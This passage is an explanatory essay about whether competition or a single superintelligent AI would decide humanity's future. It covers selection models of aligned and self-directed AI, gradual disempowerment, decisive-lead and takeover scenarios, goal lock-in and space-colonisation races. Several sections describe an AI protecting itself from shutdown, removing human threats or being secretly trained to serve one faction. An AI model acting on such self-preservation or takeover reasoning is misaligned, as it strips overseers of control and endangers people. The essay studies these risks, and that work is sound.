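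People might also stop choosing AI systems carefully. Telling aligned systems from the others takes effort, and people who make no effort may benefit just as much from the aligned systems that result. In the model, if everyone benefits equally, careful people have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, careful choosing can spread, but only once enough people are already doing it.

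### When humans survive

Selection may favour some alignment without favouring enough to keep humans alive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth, self-directed activity reduces it, and both matter more as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI can also outgrow humans without their help, humans survive only if the aligned share is above a certain threshold. When there is no limit to AI's influence, the threshold is

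harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

where the benefit comes from aligned activity and the harm from the same amount of self-directed activity. If the two are equally large, at least half of all AI activity has to be aligned. With the 1.6% share from the example, humans would survive only if aligned activity did more than about 60 times as much good as self-directed activity did harm.

In this model, AI can't drive people to extinction if it needs them to recover from shocks. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer AI systems, so shocks reduce the AI population and the harm to people decreases. Butler was right to that extent, although people might still suffer repeated declines.

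The outcome can also depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that started from the same conditions and differed only in the timing of the shocks. Human help increased with population, and AI could partly recover by itself. In 52% of the simulations, the human population grew quickly enough to push alignment above the threshold within ten human generations.

These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured the quantities in the formulas. Lo and Zhao say their thresholds are not forecasts. They also assume the harm from self-directed AI instead of deriving it from an account of the economy. A chatbot that pleased paying customers and spent all its income on copying itself would count as self-directed, even though its customers might be better off.

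The formula for the aligned share also requires copies in a lineage to act independently, but copies of one AI model may well behave alike. If all the copies in a lineage did the same thing, the lineage could no longer reduce its risk by mixing the two kinds of behaviour. In the worked example, selection would then favour no alignment at all, even without self-recovery.

Selection can also be slow. In three cases that Lo and Zhao simulated, AI lineages typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to approach the favoured share. At 50 AI generations per human generation, that is 12 to 45 human generations. People would probably have redesigned the systems many times by then.

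### Gradual disempowerment

AI could weaken people's position without being selfish in the ordinary sense. If a firm replaces its clerks with an obedient program, they lose their jobs however the program is described. Hendrycks would often call its behaviour selfish, because it spreads at the clerks' expense, while Boudry and Friederich would call the program domesticated.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply this thought to whole societies and argue that people could lose power even if no AI system disobeys anyone. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Each organisation that replaces people with AI may gain, but people as a group become less necessary and lose some of their power to object. Losses in one area can then lead to losses in another. For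 example, people who no longer earn wages have less money to spend on politics, and a government that taxes AI companies has less reason to worry about a strike.

Lo and Zhao describe a related process in an appendix, in which people either keep the ability to manage without AI and have fewer descendants in normal times, or depend on it completely and have none if it fails. The share of people who stay independent under selection is the probability of a failure in a generation divided by the fraction by which independence reduces descendants. If independence reduces descendants by 30% and AI fails in 15% of human generations, half of people stay independent. If AI fails a tenth as often, only 5% do. Real failures would rarely be so deadly, and people can change their habits within their lifetimes. But people would plausibly stop preparing for failures as failures became rarer.

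Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that people would still have votes and property. Governments already look after pensioners, who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. If AI systems were loyal, people could also ask them for advice, learn early that they were losing influence, and do something about it.

This is a good answer to the claim that people lose all their power when they lose their jobs. But pensioners live in societies where most adults, often including their own children, are still needed. Good advice would not remove the pressure to compete, either. A loyal adviser might correctly tell every manager that his firm would go bankrupt if it kept its human staff while its rivals did not. The managers would need some way to act together. Much therefore depends on whether laws and property rights can last once the people they protect are no longer useful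 to anyone powerful.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

AI might also affect which people have children. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks has suggested that this could happen through everyday uses such as matchmaking and artificial companionship, without gene editing. He has also speculated that relying on machines to remember things could speed up a long-term trend towards smaller brains. Any such change would probably be as slow as the genetic shifts linked to schooling, while by Lo and Zhao's figures, dozens of generations of AI would pass in each human generation. By the time people had begun to adapt to one kind of AI companion, companies might be selling a very different kind.

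In 2025, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg made the more radical argument that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. Long ago, two kinds of microbe that had reproduced separately combined to form the complex cells that make up all animals and plants, and selection came to act on the combination. Biologists call such events major evolutionary transitions.

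In his earlier *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey distinguishes changes in how living things store and pass on information from changes that also create a new unit for selection to act on. Humans and AI would form a new unit only if children inherited the interactions between them that affect reproductive success. Close cooperation is not enough. Suppose parents passed on a personal AI system to each child, it guided the child's health, work and choice of partner, and families with better systems had more children. Selection could then act on the family and its AI together. If children instead got whatever system was on sale when they grew up, they would not form a unit with it, just as people don't with their phones.

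At present the partnership is also one-sided. Both ancestors of our cells were living things, while AI began as a product. AI could become part of how human families reproduce and still be a tool, like clothing or medicine. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that evolving as a single unit would not be enough to make humans and AI think as one.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also write about a major transition, but they fear that AI would be the new kind of individual and that humans would not be part of it. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a transition in which AI "will replace or at least dominate humans".

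### Merging with machines to keep up

Elon Musk, a founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said in 2017 that people would need to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant. According to *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicts that humans will either merge with a non-organic system or have their brains replaced by intelligent software.

The argument is that AI is becoming better than people at more and more kinds of work. People can't improve their brains nearly as fast, but they could connect them to computers. Those who did would be more productive than those who did not, so others would have to follow.

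This gives people a reason to compete with one another, as in the earlier game with two families. But a lawyer with an implant might still be unable to compete with an AI system working alone. To make the lawyer competitive, the implant would have to let the brain add something worth more than the cost of supporting a human being.

Mixed teams of people and AI may do well for a time, because a varied group often makes better decisions than a single expert. But Hendrycks points out that a jury of adults does not improve if toddlers join it. He also notes that computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons. If an AI system could think a million times faster than a person, each second it waited for a human reply would be like 11 days to us. The real gap could be much smaller, because chip speed is not the same as speed of thought. A faster connection between brain and computer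 would still leave the brain as slow as before, and an employer might do better to remove the person from the process.

A merged person could improve further by replacing more of the brain with faster parts, as in Bostrom's story of minds that outsource their abilities one by one. The person might remain competitive at each step, but less of the original human would be left. Merging could therefore lead to Harari's alternative, in which software replaces the brain.

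A better reason to want such a connection is that it could help a paralysed person speak or move, a benefit that wouldn't disappear if other people had it too. Another is that it might help people understand and supervise AI, though an implant that let someone influence a computer might also let the computer influence them.

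## One superintelligent system deciding for everyone

Competition among AI systems would end if one became too powerful for any company, army or other AI to resist. Such a system would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and it would not have to be efficient to survive. New human traits would then spread only if the system promoted or allowed them.

This half of the claim depends on three premises. One AI must gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to overcome all opposition. It must keep the goals it had when it won, or its victory would not settle anything for long. Its goals must also affect what humans may become. A system whose only goal was to prevent nuclear war might leave parents and employers to compete over enhancements as before.

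### Whether one developer could pull far ahead

The usual argument for a decisive lead starts with AI that can do AI research, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total mental work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as human mental work. The difference matters little while AI contributes only a small share of the total. But if human and AI effort are equal this year, at one unit each, and human effort grows by 4% while AI effort grows 25-fold, the total will rise from 2 units to about 26 next year.

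MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect slower gains in fields such as drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments.

In 2026 no developer is far ahead. Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no later model has stayed there for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. That month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, according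 to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

The gap between countries is also small. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that the best American model led its Chinese rivals by 2.7% in March 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese models that anyone can download matched the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute compared the models on cybersecurity tasks, so the gap may differ for other work.

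Public rankings can miss a company's lead because they cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its flagship with fewer safeguards, only to organisations that pass its checks, and OpenAI similarly restricts its strongest security model. Either company could also have a better model that it hasn't announced.

The rankings are also indirect evidence about how much AI already speeds up AI research. If AI gave the leading developer a large and growing advantage, that developer should stay on top for longer, but none has. Perhaps the gains are still modest, or every laboratory benefits about equally. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's published timeline put recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, in early 2027. Anthropic has a stake in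 that forecast, and the forecast doesn't show that one developer would gain more than the others.

A short lead could matter more if progress accelerated. If the leader is seven weeks ahead and research runs at ten times its present speed, its lead amounts to as much progress as now takes 70 weeks, or about 16 months. To make the lead decisive, the leader would have to use those seven weeks to do something its rivals couldn't undo, such as disabling their data centres.

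Several obstacles could prevent one AI developer from gaining a decisive lead. Rivals can hire its staff, steal its designs or learn from its products. New chip factories and power stations take time to build, however good the plans. Governments with nuclear weapons might also threaten a company or country that seemed about to overpower them. A decisive lead is still possible, but developers' present positions give little reason to expect one unless AI research accelerates very sharply.

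### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues against relying on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out what is good and then do it. If every such system did this, it would matter less who built the winning one. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that, in principle, a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent system could use that skill to cure diseases, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

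One objection is that moral facts might exist, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday, and so would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man might still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

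The thesis also fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. But it doesn't depend on that view, because even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh them.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have room for complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis covers only which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build or how hard it is to give an AI a particular goal. Bostrom thought in 2012 that a simple goal would be easier to install than human-like values. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their goals may turn out closer to ours than a random choice would be, but they might still not be close enough if a system had complete control.

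The thesis implies that the outcome depends on the goals the winning system actually has. It also bears on whether those goals would affect what humans may become, because a system might have no goals concerning human nature at all. Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, which gives a reason to think such a system would interfere anyway. A system can do more to achieve its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to protect itself even if it places no value on its own existence. Enhanced humans who might switch it off or build a rival would threaten a sand-counting system as much as any other.

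The system has this reason to control people only while they threaten it. If it were so powerful that nothing humans did to themselves could endanger it, it might ignore their choices, provided it had no use for their land and energy.

### What different goals would mean for enhancement

If the system's goals had nothing to do with human welfare, it might kill everyone to remove a threat or obtain resources. If it kept some people alive, it would permit the changes that made them useful or harmless to it. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, including the people who built the system. Competition might have contributed if companies, afraid of losing to one another, had hurried to release a system they didn't understand. But competition would have no further influence once the system was in control.

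A small group might instead succeed in making the system pursue the group's goals. The group would then decide what happened to enhancement. It could offer everyone a longer life, ban all changes to human genes, or make obedience compulsory from birth. By Assadi's test, humanity would have chosen its future in each case, even if the group were a few executives or generals, so the test is very easy to pass. MacAskill and Moorhouse list a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the challenges that would remain even if AI did exactly as it was told.

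In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed an essay that called for outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, according to International Business Times. Evaluators with such access might notice an attempt to train a system to secretly serve one faction. They would help less if a government openly took over a company and gave the orders.

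Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, proposed a way to avoid both outcomes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Programmers would build an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had spent longer growing up together and were closer to the people they wish they were. They would not give it their own idea of a good future. The AI would act where people's improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky wanted to require more agreement for pushing people towards a particular future than for stopping them from doing something they would regret.

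Suppose that nearly everyone, after this imagined reflection, would want to end the contest in which families buy enhancements only to keep up with one another. The AI could then stop it, even though each family would have kept buying if left alone. If people would still disagree about whether to make children more cheerful, the AI would leave that decision to parents, and competition might settle it unless people would also agree to prevent that. The programmers would have chosen the procedure, but nobody would have chosen the details of the result, which people would have approved of if they had thought about it for long enough.

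The procedure might not give a single answer. The research on embryo screening showed that people's opinions can depend on what they have just read. Longer reflection might remove such effects, or people might reach different conclusions depending on what they considered first. Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* compares people's values to partly worked clay. An adult's values are more settled than a child's, but some questions about them may have no answer until something shapes the person further. An AI that extrapolated such a person's wishes would then do some of the shaping.

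He also notes that the method gives power to the people alive when the AI is built, a tiny fraction of everyone their choice would affect. The programmers would have to decide whether to include children, animals or digital minds, and what counts as knowing more. These decisions could change the result as much as anything the AI discovered about people's wishes.

### Whether an AI could keep its goals

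Bostrom expects most advanced agents to protect their final goals. A system whose goal is to cure diseases will cure more of them if it keeps that goal, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it. He allows that an agent might take on a new goal, such as always keeping its promises, so that others would trust it enough to make deals. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if storing it took more resources than that part was likely to be worth, or its original goals might include becoming more compassionate. A system with no equals would have little need to win others' trust.

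Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that human-level AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss, and to run institutions that pursued them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions are bad at preserving goals. Assadi points out that writing never captures everything its author meant, that books decay, and that leaders die and are often succeeded by people who disagree with them.

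An AI institution could store a whole digital mind that understood its founders' goals, instead of just a written constitution. It could keep copies of that mind in many places, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. The systems doing the daily work could start from the stored original, and the institution could reset them if they drifted. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the mind and ask it.

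Suppose each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming corrupt in any year, independently of the others. Once a year, the institution restores every copy to the version that most of them share. The original is then lost only if most copies become corrupt in the same year.

| Copies | Chance of losing the original in a year | Average time until loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |
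| 3 | about 3 in a million | about 330,000 years |
| 5 | about 1 in 100 million | about 100 million years |
| 7 | about 1 in 29 billion | about 29 billion years |

Seven copies would be enough to last twice the present age of the universe. But the calculation fails if one cause can damage every copy at once, as a virus or a flaw in the shared design might. And if the founders trained the system badly, error correction would preserve the wrong goals just as reliably.

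Old goals are also hard to apply to a new world. Suppose the founders wanted to protect human beings, and a thousand years later the institution had to decide whether people with half their brains replaced by software were still human. A mind fresh from storage wouldn't know enough about that world to answer well. If it spent years learning, the experience might change its values, and a reset would erase what it had learned. The institution could ask many fresh copies and compare their answers, but it would have to choose how to brief them, and that choice might affect the answers.

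Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea of lasting AI-run societies in a series of essays about this century's importance, but later chose it as one of the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument is more detailed, but nobody has tested a software institution over even a century. Their argument is strongest on storage, which engineers already understand, and weaker on whether a system could keep applying its goals faithfully in circumstances its founders never imagined.

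The conclusion also depends on a ruler that wants permanence and is powerful enough to defeat any outside threat. People who valued further moral progress might deliberately leave their successors free to change course.

### Lewis and the Conditioners

C. S. Lewis doubted that humans would be choosing what they became, even if they learned to control human nature. In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis (1944) argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. A passenger on an aeroplane, for example, has no power to fly, only the owner's permission to come along. Similarly, Lewis argued that if one generation learned to shape its descendants as it pleased, all later generations would be weaker, however good their machines, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use those machines. A small minority of that generation,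 whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would have the actual control.

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought they used to pass on values that they believed applied to themselves too. He called these values the *Tao*, meaning moral principles that he found in many traditional cultures and thought objectively true. The Conditioners would regard the *Tao* as something they could manufacture. They would have to decide whether their descendants should have a sense of duty, and Lewis thought they couldn't settle this by appealing to duty. "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge," he wrote. They couldn't appeal to the survival of the species either, since they would also be deciding whether people should care about that.

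In his view, the Conditioners would be left with only whatever they happened to want, and those wants would come from heredity or the state of their digestion. Just when humanity seemed to have conquered nature completely, the natural impulses of a few people would govern everyone. Some of those impulses might be kind, but the Conditioners would have no reason to prefer the kind ones.

Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, considers some of these concerns profound and thinks technology has made it more likely since Lewis's day that people will be able to modify human motivation. Carlsmith takes Lewis seriously for a similar reason, because people who build powerful AI could end up in something like the Conditioners' position. If Lewis is right, a small group that gave an AI its goals would not really be choosing them. Yudkowsky's method would have the same problem, since it starts from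 people's wishes. But Lewis's argument wouldn't show that competition decides, because impulses that depend on heredity and digestion don't favour whatever spreads or wins, even if evolution shaped many of them long ago.

Carlsmith's main reply is that people can see their values as products of nature and still hold them. For example, someone who could make herself love rocks and cruelty instead of joy could refuse because she doesn't want the change to lead to more cruelty and less joy. Lewis would object that she is using her love of joy to judge whether to keep it. Carlsmith answers that if there is no *Tao*, she has to judge by the values she already has, and that she isn't confused in doing so.

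Carlsmith's argument is stronger than Lewis's. A parent who learns how evolution produced parental love doesn't usually stop loving their children, so we have no reason to expect the Conditioners to lose all their values except selfish ones. Lewis is right that the Conditioners' choices would start from values they had not chosen, but the same is true of every human decision, including those made by people who believe in the *Tao*.

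Carlsmith adds that the argument would also condemn ordinary parents. If there is no objective morality, a father who teaches his son to share is also imposing his own preferences. Even if Lewis is right that only objective values can prevent tyranny, this doesn't show that such values exist. Carlsmith doesn't dismiss them, and thinks that if they exist, it is overwhelmingly important not to lose sight of them. But he complains that Lewis offers no advice to people who find that they don't exist.

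Carlsmith also rejects the idea that descendants are slaves if their ancestors chose their values. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy, and picks Bob. Bob will use his abilities to create joy, as his creator expected, but nobody is forcing him. He can think and choose as freely as if chance had produced him. If Alice already existed and didn't want to change, breaking into her house and altering her brain until she agreed with Bob would be much closer to tyranny.

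On this view, choosing between embryos is like creating Bob, while a government that secretly drugged its citizens to make them docile would be treating them like Alice. Carlsmith warns that current AI training may be closer to the second case, because companies repeatedly alter a system that already exists. If such systems can have interests of their own, some might not want the changes. He accepts that tyranny is possible without altering anyone, since a dictator could fill the future with happy, loyal copies of himself without changing anyone's mind.

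## Whether agents with good values can keep pace

If no single system takes control, competition continues. The argument that Bostrom's eudaemonic agents will lose assumes that they spend some of their resources on friendship, art or the care of others during the competition, while their rivals spend everything on winning. But someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips both need the galaxy first, so until they have it, both have the same reasons to save, invest and defend themselves.

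### Competing first and spending later

In 2012 Carl Shulman applied this idea to space. He imagined two civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at the same time from neighbouring places. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand at almost full speed until their probes had reached the farthest galaxies within range, and only then start creating happy lives.

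A plan for what to do after the race would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. A probe that builds more probes needs an AI, star maps and a vast library of designs, and the plan might add a billionth to that data. Most of the probe's mass would be engines, fuel and shielding. If the extra load slowed the Eudaimonians by a trillionth, they would be a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four light-days, behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years. Collisions with dust would make a bigger difference.

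Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within several billion light-years are reachable, so a tiny handicap doesn't have long to build up. In an endless universe, even a handicap of a trillionth would eventually be fatal to the Eudaimonians. Error correction would also help to stop their probes from mutating into Locusts on the way. If the two sides did equally well, the Eudaimonians would get about half of everything.

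Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the idea a general form and a name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from the theory of games like noughts and crosses, where an extra mark on the board never hurts. The second player can't have a sure way to win such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then steal the second player's strategy. Christiano's assumption is that people could match any strategy an AI with alien goals might use to gain influence over the long-run future, and with similar resources would gain about as much. If that holds, people who started with 99% of the world's resources could expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

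In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value, so the children don't need to be able to fight. Carlsmith thinks human workers will be hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI at almost everything, but human values might still compete if AI systems worked for people, who spent the proceeds on what they cared about.

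This picture depends on AI that reliably does what its owners want. Such AI may be difficult or expensive to make, which would put those who build it at a disadvantage. Carlsmith sets that problem aside and asks whether some goals would put an AI at a disadvantage even if engineers could give it any goal they liked.

### The cost of spending early

Few people would postpone everything they valued until the end of a race. Suppose two agents have equal fortunes that earn 5% a year, compounding continuously. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fraction *s* of its returns on what it values. After *t* years, the second fortune as a fraction of the first is

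*e*^(−0.05*st*)

which falls to a half after ln 2 ÷ (0.05*s*) years.

| Share of returns spent | Years until the spender has half as much as the other | Growth of the spender's fortune by then | Growth of the other fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,390 | about 6 × 10²⁹-fold | about 10³⁰-fold |
| 10% | about 139 | 512-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 20% | about 69 | 16-fold | 32-fold |
| 50% | about 28 | 2-fold | 4-fold |

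Spending 20% would matter within a lifetime, but spending 1% would hardly matter. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, estimates that the reachable universe has around 10²² stars. A fortune is therefore unlikely to grow 10³⁰-fold, and growth would probably stop before someone spending 1% fell that far behind.

The agent in the table that spends 20% suffers only the milder of Bostrom's two kinds of defeat, a shrinking share, and is still 16 times richer than when it started. That is a very good result if it wanted to feed a family or keep an orchestra going, but not if it wanted the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible, because it then loses whatever its rival took.

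A shrinking share can also lead to extinction. Land near a city doesn't become more plentiful as people get richer, so a bidder whose income has grown 16-fold will get less of it if rivals' incomes have grown 32-fold. Military power also depends on how much rivals have. Once the total stops growing, an agent whose share keeps falling has less each year, until it can no longer pay for what it needs to survive.

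### Whether competition rewards patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argues that natural selection doesn't inherently favour selfishness. It has seemed to do so because animals pursue goals that are close in space and time, so those that directly wanted food, sex and territory multiplied. Humans also can't pass on their values reliably, since children form their own and new staff gradually change what a charity stands for. Christiano thinks that if people could build agents that planned far ahead and kept their values, selection would favour the ones that cared most about the distant future.

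Christiano calls this selection for patience. Investors who can wait earn more, and people who care how a country is governed in 100 years will use their influence on that instead of on this year's victories. Influence would gradually shift from wishes about one's own comfort to wishes about the long-run future. Christiano believes these long-run wishes are fairly generous. He expects a future shaped by them to be perhaps ten times worse than one shaped by his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

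Economists have studied a similar question about markets. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets reward firms that make profits, even by luck. In 1953 Milton Friedman added that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profits, since firms that behaved very differently would fail. Neither proved this, and later work showed that it holds only under certain conditions. In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied investors who all save at the same rate. The investors whose bets came closest to maximising the average logarithm of growth won, so an investor with correct beliefs but the wrong appetite for risk could lose to one with mistaken beliefs.

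The results are clearer when investors choose how much to save and markets are complete, which means that people can buy or sell a claim that pays out in any possible circumstance. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that, among equally patient investors in such a market, those who predict accurately survive and the rest lose out. Blume and Easley generalised this in 2006. In simple cases, they could rank investors by a survival index:

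survival index = ln *β* − *D*

Here *β* measures patience. An investor with a *β* of 0.95 values a benefit next year at 95% of what it would be worth now. *D* measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero if the beliefs are correct. In the long run, any investor whose index is below the highest ends up with a share of consumption close to zero.

Suppose two investors bet every year on a fair coin. Ann knows it is fair and has a *β* of 0.95. Ben thinks it lands heads 60% of the time, so for him

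*D* = ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

If Ben's *β* is 0.96, his extra patience is worth ln(0.96/0.95), or about 0.010, and Ann eventually gets almost everything. If his *β* is 0.98, his extra patience is worth about 0.031, and he eventually gets almost everything despite being wrong about the coin.

The formula does not include what investors want to buy, so a hospital charity and a yacht collector with the same patience and accuracy would both survive. This is good evidence for Christiano's claim when the theorem's conditions hold.

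Those conditions are strict. Blume and Easley showed that if some claims aren't for sale, an investor with mistaken beliefs can survive and even displace one with correct beliefs, for instance by overestimating the return on savings and so saving more. The theorem also assumes that total output stays within fixed bounds. In an economy that keeps growing, survival also depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value for each investor.

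The larger gap, when the models are applied to a contest over the future, is that they assume a fixed set of investors whose property is safe and who save in order to consume eventually. Nobody in the models copies themselves, invades a neighbour or claims an unowned star. The theorem also doesn't specify who starts with the money. Carlsmith points out that markets serve preferences in proportion to the wealth behind them, so a paperclip maker and a staple maker could trade very efficiently in a world that contained nothing good.

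Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, grants that altruists who plan ahead may survive but doubts that they would take over. In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), he points out that corporations and armies already plan strategically, and he can't see how caring about the next million years would help anyone displace them. Rich egoists will also invest in advanced AI, and an egoist who expected to live for billions of years would have as much reason to be patient as any altruist. In the economists' model, both would then survive.

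Tomasik therefore expects altruism to remain a minority value, roughly as common among the powerful as it is now. He also distinguishes two things people call altruism. Helping others who can return the favour makes an agent more successful, so it should last. Compassion for those who can never return it, such as animals, might fade if it is a by-product of emotions that no longer help agents compete. This is a serious problem for Christiano's optimism, since patient agents could cooperate well with one another and still ignore everyone who had no power.

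*Should we expect the future to be good* doubts that people with our values would gain disproportionate influence, or that they would necessarily make the future go well if they did. In a reply to a reader, Christiano accepted that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance that people would handle this at between 50% and 90%. But he thinks altruists with only 1% of the world's resources would create most of the world's value, because few others would try to create large numbers of happy lives.

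### Hanson's colonisation race

In space, the first to reach a star might keep it, and nobody could save up to buy it later. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) works out who would lead such a race. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, and use its resources to grow. They then launch "seeds" towards more distant oases, where the process repeats. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, that colonies act independently, that their values vary or can change, and that the race has gone on for a long time.

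Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then produces

*G* = *N*/*A*

new colonies. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, *G* is 10. But colonists could trade some of that growth for speed, either by launching sooner, before they had the resources for 1,000 seeds, or by sending seeds farther at greater risk. The descendants of those who did so would pull ahead and become the new front. Somebody could then do the same to them. The process stops only when *G* has fallen to 1, so that just one seed from each colony survives on average and nobody at the front has any growth left to trade.

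A colony that kept a tenth of its resources for concerts would fall behind. Colonists would also devote huge amounts of resources to making seeds tougher. If only one plain seed in a trillion survived a journey, halving the danger at every point along the way would raise the odds to one in a million. On average, as many would survive from a million of these tougher seeds as from a trillion plain ones. Halving the danger again would raise the odds to one in 1,000.

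In Hanson's model, colonists would be in such a hurry to reach the front that they might leave vast resources unused in large, almost empty regions rather than burn everything. Hanson (2008) says that how our descendants behave in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, and doesn't assume that such a race is inevitable.

Shulman accepted that his Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as the extra speed gained them more than they burned. But speed would gain them less as the universe filled up, and they would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached. They could stop burning resources well before the end, which a selected population in Hanson's model has no reason to do.

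Sandberg gives two further reasons to expect less waste. Hanson imagines many short journeys, which give selection many generations to work with. Probes that flew straight from one galaxy to another would go through far fewer. Burning resources also has diminishing returns because nothing can travel faster than light. If probes make up a fraction *f* of the available mass and perfect engines turn the rest into launch energy, their speed is

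*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Resources worth twice the mass of the probes would give 87% of light speed, ten times would give 99.5%, and 100 times would give 99.995%.

The last half a percent of light speed could still decide who arrived first, since it saves about five million years over a billion light-years. But at such speeds a grain of dust hits with the energy of a bomb, and interstellar gas acts as a beam of radiation, so there is some practical limit. Once both sides had reached it, neither could gain by using more resources, except by sending extra probes to improve its odds. Sandberg concludes that settlement needn't waste a significant share of the universe, but he warns that there could still be major waste if settlers don't have good ground rules before they lose contact with one another.

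Sandberg also finds that if two groups start from the same place and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places faster. This supports strategy stealing, since the result depends on what each side starts with, not on what it wants. But a weaker group can still win if the leader launches too soon. In one of Sandberg's examples, the leader sets off at once for a destination 200 light-years away and takes 240 years. Its weaker rival would take 361 years if it did the same, but if the rival first spends a few decades or less collecting resources nearby, it can get there in 214.

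### Locust-like values

Carlsmith thinks writers on competition often confuse two problems. In the first, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. If the Eudaimonians and a civilisation of paperclip makers burn half their stars in a race, both would have preferred to go slowly and divide the universe. Arms races have the same problem, as do two families that buy enhancements only to keep up with each other. An agreement may be hard to reach and harder to enforce, but all sides want one, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology would help them make promises that others could trust.

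The second problem involves agents that value growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, which Carlsmith calls "locust-like". He imagines them burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If doing this let an agent claim an extra half a galaxy, the Eudaimonians and the paperclip makers would both refuse, since they would lose a whole galaxy to gain half of one. Locust-like agents don't count the burning as a loss. Their rivals can copy them only by destroying more than they gain, and can't offer them a deal to burn less, because they don't want to burn less.

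Shulman's Locusts are therefore less dangerous than Carlsmith's only if wasteful burning adds little speed. That depends on the physics of space travel, which Carlsmith doesn't claim to know. He thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on such agents, despite the dangers of enforcing them.

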